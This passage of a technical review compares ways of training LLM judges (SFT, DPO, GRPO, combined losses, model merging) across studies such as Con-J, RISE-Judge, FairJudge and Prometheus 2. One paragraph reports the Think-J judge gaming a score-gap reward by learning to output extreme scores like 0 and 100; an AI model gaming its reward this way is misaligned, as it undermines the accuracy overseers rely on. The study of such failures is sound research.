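Hints added 11.1 points in creative writing and 1.9 in code. Without hints, items on which all eight judgments agreed produced no pairs, so the judge had less training data. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having more data from the effect of the hinted pairs' quality.

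The SFT term made no clear difference in creative writing or code, but removing it lowered the score in mathematics by 3.7 points. The average reward of the preferred judgments in that run was −2.37, compared with −0.73 in creative writing and −0.46 in code. Ye and colleagues conclude that the SFT term stabilised training by preventing this fall in reward.

That explanation is doubtful because the SFT term is so small. If β is 0.1, the DPO loss at the start of training pushes the preferred judgment's log-probability up 50,000 times as hard as an SFT term with this weight. The DPO push weakens as the margin grows, but it would equal the SFT push only at a margin of about 11.5. Variation between training runs could also explain the gap.

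### What happened to Con-J's rationales

Con-J sorts the judgments in each pair by verdict alone, so training affects the rationales only indirectly. Six annotators graded judgments on 100 mathematics items, with three annotators per item. After training, the rationales' average correctness rose from 2.95 to 3.47 out of 5, while their consistency with the verdict fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.87 out of 3. GPT-4o's grades showed the same pattern across six checkpoints, as the number of training pairs grew from 2,000 to 64,000.

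Most of the inconsistent rationales did not favor either answer. One described the first answer as accurate and the second as correct, and Con-J then picked the second. When GPT-4o graded consistency at 1 or 2, the verdict was right only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall. A vague rationale is therefore a sign that the verdict may be wrong.

Better rationales in the pairs may also improve the verdicts. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o's grades of the rationales to form two training sets of 3,181 pairs each. The judge trained on the higher-graded rationales reached 67.6% accuracy, and the judge trained on the lower-graded ones reached 64.3%. But the sets contained different items, and the low-graded rationales probably came from harder items, so the rationales may not explain the whole gap.

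Another experiment deliberately biased the mathematics data by adding a redundant summary to every preferred answer. On ordinary test items where the better answer was not the longer one, Con-J was right 58.7% of the time, and a version trained without rationales was right 47.1% of the time. When the better answer was longer, Con-J was right 68.0% of the time, and the version without rationales was right 83.0% of the time. This pattern is consistent with the version without rationales relying more on length. Writing a rationale reduced the bias but did not remove it.

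### Self-Rationalization: DPO after SFT

Con-J's pairs came from a model with no judge training. Trivedi and colleagues instead started with an SFT judge. To make it, they trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ratings and another on comparisons, then merged the weights. This judge wrote 10 judgments for each training item. The preferred judgment in a pair had to match the known score, and the rejected one had to be at least two points away from that score.

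They ran DPO on 5,000 items, sampled new judgments from the improved judge on another 500, and ran DPO again. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, as a fraction, and correlation with human ratings on BiGGen-Bench.

| Judge | RewardBench | BiGGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| DPO only | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| SFT with rationales | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| SFT on verdicts without rationales | 0.72 | 0.47 |
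| SFT, then more SFT on the best of 10 judgments | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| SFT, then one DPO stage on 8,000 samples | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| SFT, then two rounds of DPO | 0.76 | 0.52 |

SFT produced most of the gain in agreement with human ratings, raising it from 0.39 to 0.49, and DPO added only 0.03. On RewardBench, SFT with rationales added only 0.02, and DPO added another 0.08. Half of that 0.08 may be a recovery from the dilution that long rationales cause, because SFT on bare verdicts had already reached 0.72 without DPO.

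The row with more SFT is the most informative control. This training used the known scores to select the best of the judge's own judgments, much as DPO did, but included no rejected ones. It did not improve the judge, which agrees with the Con-J result. Once a judge can write correct judgments, it seems to learn little from copying more of them, and to learn more when they are contrasted with its mistakes.

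Trivedi and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the pairs:

| How they chose the preferred judgment | RewardBench | BiGGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the known score, rejected score at least 2 points away | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Matches the known score, rejected score at least 1 point away | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Matches the majority of the judge's own scores, at least 2 points away | 0.72 | 0.51 |
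| The judge grades its own judgments | 0.68 | 0.49 |

Allowing one-point differences lowered the correlation with human ratings to 0.46, below the SFT judge's 0.49. Many such differences are probably not real errors. In the Moon example, a reasonable person could give answer B a 3. If the judgment with the 3 is the rejected one in a pair, the judge learns a distinction that the annotators might not make reliably.

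Majority voting did fairly well without using the known scores. When the judge graded its own judgments, it favoured those with higher scores. DPO on the resulting pairs left its RewardBench score at the SFT level.

The paper reports that three annotators preferred the final judge's rationales 62% of the time. This is the average of 55% against the SFT judge and 69% against the judge with more SFT. The 55% measures what DPO added, which is only a small advantage. The annotators saw only items on which both judges gave the same score, so the scores could not influence their choice.

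DPO seems to have improved the verdicts more directly. When Trivedi and colleagues asked the final judge for a score without a rationale, it still reached 0.74 on RewardBench, compared with 0.69 for the SFT judge given the same instruction.

### Reinforcement learning in place of DPO

DPO normally works from a fixed set of pairs. As the judge changes, it stops making some of the mistakes in that set and may start making new ones. Trivedi and colleagues addressed this by sampling new judgments after the first round. Reinforcement learning samples them throughout training.

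Many recent judges, including *FairJudge*, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The judge writes several judgments of the same item, and each receives a reward, such as 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then calculates an "advantage" for each judgment:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of five judgments are correct, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each correct judgment then has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82, so training makes the correct judgments more probable and the wrong ones less probable. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from a reference model keep the changes moderate. If all five judgments are right or all five are wrong, the rewards are equal and the item provides no training signal, just as it would yield no pair for DPO.

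Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a fairly direct comparison of GRPO with DPO in *J1*. They trained J1 with GRPO on the same 22,000 synthetic comparisons used to train an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, with two rounds of DPO. The scores below are accuracy percentages. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, an item counts as correct only if the judge is right in both answer orders.

| Test | 8B, DPO (EvalPlanner) | 8B, GRPO (J1) | 70B, DPO (EvalPlanner) | 70B, GRPO (J1) |
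|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 53.0 | 59.2 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 83.0 | 85.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 73.4 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 30.2 | 42.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 45.3 | 48.3 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

J1 leads by an average of 5.6 points at the smaller size and 1.8 at the larger. EvalPlanner wins only on RewardBench at 70 billion parameters, even though Whitehouse and colleagues used that test to choose which version of J1 to report.

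J1 and EvalPlanner differed in more than their training algorithms. J1 was trained on every pair of answers in both orders, which helps on tests that require consistency. A smaller J1 trained on each pair in only one random order scored 36.6 on JudgeBench and kept about half of its lead over EvalPlanner. The prompts also differed, but J1 did about as well with a prompt in EvalPlanner's style. GRPO probably accounts for part of J1's advantage.

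*Think-J* compares the methods within one project. It first trained each model with SFT on 707 comparisons with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then continued with either a combined DPO and SFT loss or GRPO. The second stage used about 9,800 examples, mostly from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. These are the overall RewardBench scores:

| Stage | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
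| Before training | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| After SFT on 707 comparisons | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Then DPO with an SFT term | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Then GRPO instead | 84.1 | 85.3 |

GRPO's lead is 0.9 points for one model and 2.0 for the other. The smaller gap could be due to chance on a test of this size. GRPO also had more training, with ten passes through the data to DPO's two, according to the settings in *Think-J*'s appendix. The difference between the two methods was small here compared with the gain both made over SFT.

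The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made a larger difference. With an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the Llama judge scored only 73.2, lower than after the initial SFT. *Think-J* attributes this to the additional model that PPO trains to predict rewards, which can make training less stable.

Reinforcement learning also depends on a well-designed reward. In one variant, the *Think-J* judge scored both answers, and the reward depended on which score was higher and by how much. The judge learned to give extreme scores such as 0 and 100, and its RewardBench score fell from 84.1 to 81.3 for Llama and from 85.3 to 82.0 for Qwen. Several changes to the reward formula failed to fix the problem.

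## Whether to use SFT first, DPO alone, or both at once

A team with good and bad judgments of the same items can run SFT and then DPO, run DPO alone, or combine the two losses in one stage. Several groups have tested part of this choice by removing a stage. In nearly all of these tests, a judge that also learns from bad judgments beats one trained only on good ones. The benefit of running SFT first is less clear, and seems to depend on what the starting model can already do and whether the judge writes a rationale.

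### RISE-Judge and the missing run

RISE-Judge, the judge from *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, has 32 billion parameters and evaluates comparisons. Its recipe uses 20,000 examples for SFT and 20,000 judgment pairs for DPO. The paper gives four scores on RewardBench:

| Training | Starting model | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87.0 |
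| SFT only | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 87.7 |
| DPO only | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 91.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 92.7 |

DPO added 4.8 points to the instruct model and 5.0 points to the SFT judge. The two judges trained with DPO differ by 0.9 points, which the paper credits to the SFT warm-up. But the DPO-only judge started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through its developer's general instruction training, while the SFT judge started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, which had only been pretrained.

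The 0.9 points are therefore the difference between preparing a model for DPO with the developer's general training and preparing it with 20,000 examples that mix judgments with some ordinary chat. It is impressive that such a small dataset did at least as well. But the comparison doesn't show whether a team that already has an instruct model should put SFT before DPO. Testing that would take a fifth run, with SFT and then DPO from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which the paper doesn't include.

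The gap is also small for a test of this size. A RewardBench score is the mean of the accuracies on four sections, so its standard error is

standard error = ¼ × √[sum over the sections of p(1 − p)/n]

where p is the accuracy on a section and n is the number of items in it. RISE-Judge scored 96.6% on ordinary chat, 83.3% on hard chat, 91.9% on safety and 98.8% on reasoning. These figures give a standard error of 0.56 points, and the 456 hard chat items alone account for 60% of the variance.

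If the two judges made unrelated errors, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 0.8 points, and a 95% interval would run from −0.7 to 2.5. They answered the same items, so their errors are probably correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would narrow the interval to between −0.2 and 2.0, which still includes zero, and variation between training runs would widen it. DPO's gains of about five points are far larger than this error, but the SFT judge's lead of 0.7 points over the instruct model is within it.

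### Easy items for SFT, hard items for DPO

RISE-Judge also used different comparisons in its two stages, because those that failed the GPT-4o filter for SFT went to the DPO stage. For DPO, the SFT judge wrote six judgments of each comparison, and the team paired correct judgments with incorrect ones.

This is a sensible use of the data, because GPT-4o's judgments are unreliable on the items it fails. But it means that the SFT-only judge trained on items that were easy for GPT-4o, while the DPO stage used the hard ones. Some of DPO's five-point gain may therefore come from the harder items instead of the DPO loss. To separate the two, the team could have run more SFT on the hard items, using the SFT judge's own correct judgments as targets. Trivedi and colleagues ran a similar control for their own judge, and the extra SFT did not help, so the loss probably matters here too.

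The DPO-only run may also have benefited from SFT indirectly. The paper describes drawing the data for its different runs from the same batch, and the SFT judge wrote the judgments in that batch. If the DPO-only run used pairs from that batch, the instruct model learned from the correct and incorrect judgments of a model already trained with SFT.

In a further experiment, the team trained 12 versions, combining 0, 10,000 or 20,000 SFT examples with 0, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 judgment pairs. Scores tended to rise with both amounts and levelled off at about 20,000 of each. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs made no obvious difference.

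The versions with 10,000 and 20,000 SFT examples both started from the pretrained-only model, so comparing them avoids the problem with the 0.9-point gap. The comparison suggests that more SFT helps a model that has had no instruction training. But the versions with no SFT again started from the instruct model, so the grid doesn't include the missing run either.

The team ran all of these comparisons on RewardBench alone to limit the resources needed for evaluation. A smaller RISE-Judge, trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Base with the same two stages, scored a respectable 88.2 on that benchmark. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter judge beat this smaller RISE-Judge by 22.58% on the harder JudgeBench. The effect of each stage could differ considerably on a test like that.

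### One starting model: the Netflix study

*From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (Ziabari, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO. Every version was trained from Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between starting models did not affect the comparison.

The judge predicts whether a Netflix viewer will play something from a row of recommended titles or skip the row. It reads up to 50 events from the viewer's history, context such as the time and device, and the titles in the row. The correct labels come from viewing logs. A row from which the viewer played a title is labeled "play", and the rows above it are labeled "skip" because the viewer must have scrolled past them.

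Under each arrangement, one judge was trained to output only a label and another to write a rationale first. A larger model supplied two rationales for each item, one arguing that the viewer would play something and one arguing that they would skip. SFT used the rationale that matched what the viewer did. DPO used that rationale as the preferred judgment and the other rationale as the rejected one. Both stages therefore used the same kind of item, unlike the stages in RISE-Judge.

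The table shows the percentage gain in macro-F1 over the untrained model with a label-only prompt. The two right-hand columns show how Ziabari and colleagues prompted the judge at test time.

| Training | Training outputs | Prompt asks for a label | Prompt asks for a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 4.21 |
| SFT | Labels | 12.23 | 11.09 |
| SFT | Rationales | −15.84 | 11.35 |
| DPO | Labels | 28.37 | 20.40 |
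| DPO | Rationales | 23.35 | 23.56 |
| SFT, then DPO | Labels | 30.58 | 19.41 |
| SFT, then DPO | Rationales | 25.74 | 32.19 |

The comparisons are fairest when the prompt matches the training. For labels, DPO alone gained 28.37% and SFT followed by DPO gained 30.58%, so running SFT first made the final macro-F1 only 1.7% higher than with DPO alone. For rationales, the gains were 23.56% and 32.19%, so running SFT first made the final score 7.0% higher.

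SFT on rationales was more useful as preparation for DPO than on its own, where it did slightly worse than SFT on labels. Writing a rationale barely helped the judge trained with DPO alone, which scored 23.35 without one and 23.56 with one. For the judge trained with both SFT and DPO, writing a rationale raised the gain from 25.74 to 32.19.

One plausible explanation is that the 8-billion-parameter judge already produces "Yes" and "No" but might rarely write anything like the rationales, which came from a larger model. DPO can adjust the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. With unfamiliar rationales, it can make one more probable relative to another without making either likely. Running SFT first teaches the judge to write such rationales, so DPO then works on text the judge might produce. Ziabari and colleagues did not test this, but they could by measuring how probable the preferred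 rationales are before and after each stage.

Extra training might also explain part of the benefit, since the two-stage judge trained on the correct outputs twice. The label-only judge got the same extra training and gained little from it, but long outputs may need more training.

Ziabari and colleagues give no error bars, test-set size or baseline macro-F1, so a small difference like the one between 28.37 and 30.58 could easily be noise. If the untrained model's macro-F1 were 50, for example, that difference would be 1.1 points and the difference for rationales 4.3 points.

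### Predicting viewers is not judging quality

The Netflix task also differs from most judging tasks because the correct answer is what one person did on one occasion, and a good row of titles can still go unwatched. To show how ambiguous the task is, Ziabari and colleagues had a strong model argue for both outcomes on 1,246 items. On 960 of them (77%), neither argument misstated the facts, so the model had made a factually sound argument for the wrong answer.

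This would be much rarer for an item like the Moon question, where any argument for the eclipse answer has to contain an error or overlook one. The Netflix judge has to learn which sound argument best predicts behaviour, whereas Con-J's pairs often separate right reasoning from wrong. DPO may have an unusually large advantage when good reasoning can lead to either verdict, because copying good arguments doesn't teach the judge which one to choose.

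Part of the gain also came from learning how often people press play. Given a label-only prompt, the untrained model predicted "play" three times as often as "skip", although the test set had equal numbers of each. SFT on labels reduced the ratio to 1.79, and the best judge had a ratio of 1.05. Ziabari and colleagues suspect that this correction explains most of the gain from SFT. It can't fully explain the later gains, because asking the untrained model for a rationale brought the ratio to a fairly balanced 0.79 but improved macro-F1 by only 4.21%.

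Even so, the finding about rationales has some support from ordinary judging. Trivedi and colleagues' judge also writes rationales, and it too scored higher on RewardBench when trained with SFT before DPO than with DPO alone.

### When SFT supplies most of the gain

In the RISE-Judge and Netflix experiments, DPO contributed more than SFT. Two studies from 2026 found the opposite on their main measure of accuracy.

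In *From Blind Guess to Informed Judgment*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained evaluators for materials science. Their judge, MaterEval, takes the composition and processing of a high-entropy alloy, a metal made from several main elements, and rates how credible or feasible the design is for one of six properties, such as strength or corrosion resistance.

To build the judgment pairs, Yu and colleagues prompted a strong model twice for each alloy. They used its judgment with expert rules in the prompt as the preferred one and its judgment without the rules, which they call a "blind guess", as the rejected one. The judge is never given the rules and has to learn them through training. The SFT data contained 47,472 judgments and 1,732 factual questions, while the DPO data contained 6,000 pairs.

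Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, trained two pairwise judges with DeCert, a method that scores rationales for soundness, coverage of the important issues, and how well they support the verdict. They used about 10,000 SFT examples and 8,000 pairs of judgments. In about 3,000 of the pairs, both judgments had the correct verdict and differed only in the quality of the rationale.

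Neither study includes a judge trained with DPO alone, but both report results after each stage. The results are the average error in the score for the materials judges, where lower is better, and percentage accuracy on HelpSteer3 for DeCert.

| Judge | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | SFT's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaterEval, Hunyuan-7B (error) | 18.77 | 9.13 | 5.76 | 74% |
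| MaterEval, Qwen3-8B (error) | 18.26 | 8.29 | 5.67 | 79% |
| DeCert, Llama-3.1-8B (accuracy) | 63.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 68% |
| DeCert, Qwen3-8B (accuracy) | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 52% |

Before training, the two materials judges got 28% and 30% right on 120 four-option questions about alloys, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. SFT raised this to 71% and 75%, and DPO then raised it to 86% and 88%. It makes sense that SFT produced most of the gain, because a model that doesn't know the subject can't learn much from comparing two judgments of an alloy. SFT also had about eight times as many examples.

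DeCert's two judges fit the same explanation. The candidate judgments came from GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B, so all of Llama's SFT targets were written by other models, and SFT added 6.2 points. Some of Qwen's targets were its own judgments, and SFT added only 3.3 points. Con-J's targets were all its own judgments, and SFT added even less. These cases are few and involve different models and datasets, but they suggest that SFT helps most when the targets contain something the model couldn't already write.

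The choice of measure can change which stage seems more important. Sun and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counted how often a judge was right in both answer orders. SFT raised Qwen's score on it from 53.6% to only 53.8%, and DPO then raised it to 62.9%, so DPO supplied almost all of the gain. For Llama, SFT still supplied 60% of the gain.

The materials results from Yu and colleagues need some caution because the reference scores are averages of ratings by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the expert rules in their prompts. The results therefore measure agreement with rule-guided models, not with experiments or human experts. The preferred judgments in the DPO pairs also came from a rule-guided model, and some of the pairs used items on which the SFT judge had done badly, so DPO's improvement could come partly from extra training on hard items. A longer SFT stage on the same 6,000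 preferred judgments would have shown how much the rejected blind guesses contributed.

### Both losses in one stage

SFR-Judge was trained with the combined loss in a single stage, although Zangooei and colleagues describe its recipe as SFT followed by DPO. When DPO follows SFT, the frozen reference model is normally the SFT judge, whereas Wang and colleagues' combined loss uses the original instruct model, which is also the starting point for training.

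The ablation on the 8-billion-parameter model compares the starting model, SFT alone and the combined loss. One row omits "response deduction", an extra task in which the model is given a judgment and must reconstruct the answers it describes. For this task, the original answers are the preferred output and a weaker model's reconstruction is the rejected one.

| Version | Comparisons (accuracy) | Classification (accuracy) | Ratings (correlation) |
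|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
| Combined loss, no response deduction | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
| Combined loss, all tasks | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

Moving from SFT to the full combined loss added 7.7 points on comparisons and 2.6 on classification, but only 0.02 to the correlation on ratings. Trivedi and colleagues similarly found that SFT provided most of the gain on human ratings, while DPO provided most of the gain on comparisons.

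Ye and colleagues' explanation for Con-J may apply here: right and wrong judgments of a comparison can share nearly all their wording. The materials evaluator is a partial exception to this division, since DPO after SFT reduced its rating error by about a third.

The ablation includes neither DPO alone nor SFT followed by DPO. It can show that the combined loss beats SFT, but not that combining the losses is better than using one after the other. Atla's small comparison did include DPO alone, and the combined loss did better, but the comparison had no judge trained with SFT and then DPO.

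RISE-Judge offers an indirect comparison, because its DPO stage includes an SFT term with a weight of 0.2. If the DPO-only run kept that term, as seems likely, it used a combined loss despite its label. The 0.9-point gap would then be between a combined stage alone and SFT followed by a combined stage, though the two runs also started from different models.

The arrangements also differ in what data they can use. A combined stage needs a rejected judgment for every example, so it can't use items that have only good judgments, while a separate SFT stage can. Once a team has an SFT judge, it can also sample that judge's mistakes for the DPO stage, as both RISE-Judge and Trivedi and colleagues did. With a single stage, the judgment pairs have to come from the starting model, a teacher or some other source, but the team has only one training run to set up and tune.

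Another experiment with SFR-Judge tests whether earlier judge training helps later DPO. Wang and colleagues trained both SFR-Judge-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 12,500 comparisons of answers that are supposed to rely on a supplied text. On ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 items of this type, the judge trained from SFR-Judge-8B scored 55.6% and the one trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.2%.

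A gap of 10.4 points is far too large to be sampling error on 2,000 items. But the earlier training used the combined loss on 680,000 examples, not a short SFT warm-up, and SFR-Judge may already have been ahead before the extra DPO. The experiment supports starting from an existing judge when one is available, but it provides little evidence about whether that judge's own training should have begun with SFT.

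### Removing one stage of three

FairJudge adds a third stage, reinforcement learning with GRPO, after SFT and DPO. SFT trains the judge on judgments that follow an explicit rubric. DPO then trains it to prefer a sound judgment over one swayed by something irrelevant, such as the order, length or formatting of the answers. GRPO is meant to make the judge's ratings agree with its comparisons.

*FairJudge* runs its training stages one after another, although it writes its overall objective as a weighted sum of the three losses. To measure each stage's effect, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter judge without that stage. Each cell below gives agreement with the reference verdicts, then macro-F1, both in %.

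| Version | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge-Benchmark-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 69.63 / 54.05 | 73.84 / 59.93 | 66.35 / 59.54 |
| No SFT | 74.07 / 68.74 | 76.32 / 63.86 | 68.62 / 57.86 |
| No DPO | 75.70 / 70.05 | 77.58 / 66.11 | 68.15 / 59.64 |
| No GRPO | 74.50 / 69.45 | 76.78 / 63.95 | 68.85 / 59.69 |
| All three stages | 76.83 / 72.18 | 78.82 / 66.78 | 71.50 / 67.63 |

The full judge has the best agreement and F1 on all three tests. The paper concludes that SFT is the most fundamental stage because removing it lowers F1 the most on every test. But on JudgeLM, F1 falls by nearly the same amount without SFT (2.92 points) as without GRPO (2.83). On the team's own benchmark, removing DPO lowers agreement more than removing SFT does, by 3.35 points against 2.88. That benchmark has about 1,000 items, so a single agreement score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.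 The table is stronger evidence for using all three stages than for ranking them.

On FairJudge-Benchmark-1K, each judge missing a training stage has an F1 score at most a fraction of a point above the untrained model's, while the full judge scores about eight points higher. Agreement rises by only about three points. This is probably because macro-F1 gives equal weight to the verdicts "A", "B" and "tie", and ties are rare. They made up 3.9% of the data the team sampled for training. If the benchmark is similar, about 40 items determine a third of its macro-F1, so a judge that starts to recognise ties can gain many points at once.

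Removing a stage also removes its data. The DPO pairs target irrelevant influences. According to the paper's appendix, the GRPO reward depends on whether a comparison verdict matches the reference scores and on how close a rating is to the reference, so GRPO gives the judge extra training in accuracy as well as consistency. To compare the methods themselves, the team would have needed to train each one on the same items.

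The version without SFT went straight from the starting model to DPO and then GRPO. Its agreement was higher than the untrained model's on all three tests, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, so an instruct model can evidently learn to judge better without an SFT stage.

de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, had a less happy result when they skipped SFT. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare biomedical answers, such as clinical calculations and details extracted from reports of trials. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and no DPO. GRPO alone lowered average accuracy by 6 points from the starting model. SFT on judgments by Claude Opus 4.6, followed by the same GRPO stage, gave the best of the trained judges, with an average accuracy of 81%.

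They infer that the judge needs some domain knowledge before reinforcement learning can help, which would fit the materials results. In GRPO, a model learns only from judgments it writes itself, so if it rarely reasons correctly about a clinical calculation, there is little good reasoning to reward. But the study covers one model and one set of GRPO settings, and a poorly tuned run could also have caused the drop.

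### Whether anyone has tested the order

de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that "training order matters". Their experiment shows that having an SFT stage mattered. They never ran GRPO first and SFT second, so the order itself went untested. The same is true of the DPO studies. The table lists which arrangements each project trained, including three from earlier sections.

| Judge | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO | Combined loss | DPO, then SFT |
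|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Netflix judge | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| SFR-Judge | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| FairJudge | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| MaterEval | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| DeCert | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Self-Rationalization | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Con-J | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Atla's 8B judges | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |

No project in this group trained both a two-stage judge and a combined-loss judge, so none compared the two directly. MINOS, an evaluator of images and text, also puts SFT first. A limited arXiv search of papers from June 2025 onward found no judge trained with DPO before SFT, though one may exist outside that search.

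The Self-taught Evaluator may be the closest case. Wang and colleagues describe its training as iterative SFT and DPO over at least five rounds. If each round continued from the last, some of the SFT would have come after DPO, but the training would still have mixed the two orders without comparing them.

One practical reason to run SFT before DPO is to teach the model the required output format. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), a study of language models that are not judges, always begins with SFT because the later stages depend on the model putting an option number where the answer belongs. Judges have a similar requirement because a program has to find the verdict in their output. A model that has only been pretrained may not produce a usable verdict. An instruct model usually can, so this reason is weaker for instruct models.

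A final SFT stage might also undo some of what DPO achieved, because the SFT loss has no term for bad judgments and they might become more probable again. But it might restore the probability of preferred judgments that DPO had made less likely. We can't tell from theory alone which effect would be larger.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tests the order of training stages. After the same SFT stage, it runs DPO and then GRPO on one copy of a model, and GRPO and then DPO on another. FairJudge's team could have tested the order of its last two stages in the same way.

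A fair test of whether SFT or DPO should come first would train two judges from the same instruct model, with the same items and amount of training, and reverse only the order. The preference pairs for DPO would have to come from a teacher or from the starting model. If they came from the SFT judge, as in RISE-Judge, the judge that began with DPO would be learning from a model that had already been through SFT.

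## Mixing ratings and comparisons in supervised fine-tuning

Many teams have both ratings and comparisons for the supervised stage, and they can use them in three ways. The simplest is to train on one type and hope that the skill carries over to the other. Joint training puts both types into one training set. Model merging trains one judge on ratings and another on comparisons, then averages their weights.

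Averaging makes sense because both judges start from the same model, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. If a weight is 0.20 in the rating judge and 0.30 in the comparison judge, an equal merge sets it to 0.25. After training the two judges, a team can try many proportions without training again, whereas joint training needs a new run for each proportion.

SFR-Judge and Selene Mini both train on all their item types together. Two experiments compare joint training with merging, and they reach opposite results.

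### Prometheus 2: merging beat joint training

*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk et al., 2024) built its comparisons from an existing set of 100,000 ratings. The set covers 20,000 instructions, each with five answers, one for each score from 1 to 5. Pairing every two answers gave ten comparisons per instruction, or 200,000 in all. The existing scores determined the winner of each pair, and GPT-4 wrote a new rationale comparing the two. The ratings and comparisons use the same 1,000 evaluation criteria, and each set has equal numbers of each verdict.

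The judges were trained from Mistral-7B-Instruct and the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The table gives their average correlation with GPT-4's scores on three rating tests and their average percentage agreement with people on three comparison tests.

| Training | 7B, ratings | 7B, comparisons | 8x7B, ratings | 8x7B, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1 | 0.541 | 74.6 |
| Ratings only | 0.539 | 64.8 | 0.625 | 64.4 |
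| Comparisons only | – | 72.6 | – | 75.4 |
| Joint | 0.485 | 73.1 | 0.595 | 75.3 |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5 | 0.670 | 79.2 |

Training on ratings alone barely helped the smaller model with comparisons and lowered the larger model's comparison score by ten points. A judge trained on both kinds of data could do both tasks. It was about as good at comparisons as a judge trained only on comparisons, but worse at ratings than a judge trained only on ratings.

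Merging had the best average in every column, but it led joint training by only 0.4 points on the 7B comparisons. The merged 7B judge's rating average of 0.624 seems wrong. It uses a correlation of 0.659 on one test, FLASK, but the main results give 0.617 for this judge and 0.659 for the larger one. With 0.617, the average would be 0.610, still far above joint training.

The comparison favours merging in one respect, because Kim and colleagues tried six merging formulas on the 7B judge and chose the one with the best average on the test sets. The chosen formula, DARE-linear, randomly drops some of each judge's changes from the starting model and scales up the rest before averaging. But plain averaging also beat joint training, with a mean correlation of 0.593 compared with 0.499 on the two rating tests other than FLASK.

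A more serious limitation is that they tested only one joint mixture. If that mixture used both sets in full, it had two comparisons for every rating, and a mixture with a larger share of ratings might have lost less on the rating tests.

### Is it only the averaging?

Averaging several models can help even when they have learned the same task, because some of their errors cancel. To check for this effect, Kim and colleagues merged two judges trained on the same item type with different random seeds. Compared with a single judge, merging lowered the correlation from 0.539 to 0.517 for rating judges and lowered agreement slightly, from 72.6% to 72.2%, for comparison judges. They concluded that the benefit comes from combining the two item types.

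They also varied the weight of each judge in the merge. The merged judge did best on rating tests with equal weights, and best on comparison tests when the rating judge had a weight of 30%. They tentatively attribute the overall result to rating and comparing being similar enough to merge but different enough to interfere with each other in joint training.

Trivedi and colleagues, among others, adopted the recipe for their Self-Rationalization judge. In *EasyJudge*, Li and Sun (2024) merged a judge trained on 10,000 ratings with one trained on 5,000 comparisons, both from Llama-3-8B. They don't report results for a jointly trained judge, so their result shows that a merged judge can work, but not that merging is better than joint training.

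### Counterfactual pairs: joint training beat merging

Zangooei and colleagues got the opposite result in October 2026 with Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation (CPA), a method for judges that only have to rate. CPA uses comparisons to show more clearly what separates a good answer from a bad one. Two answers to different questions differ in many ways, so their labels don't show which difference mattered.

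CPA turns a yes/no rating item into a comparison item by writing a second answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. In the Moon example, answer B gives the Earth's shadow as the cause, so its label is "No". A second answer could be "We see part of the Moon's lit half, and the visible part changes during the month." This keeps the length and style of answer B but corrects the cause. In the new comparison item, the judge has to choose the answer that gives the correct cause.

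In the experiments, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the second answers. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two answers in both orders, and the pair entered the training set only if DeepSeek-R1 chose the intended answer both times. Otherwise, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a new second answer, up to a fixed number of attempts. The sizes of the training sets imply that about 91% of rating items got an accepted second answer.

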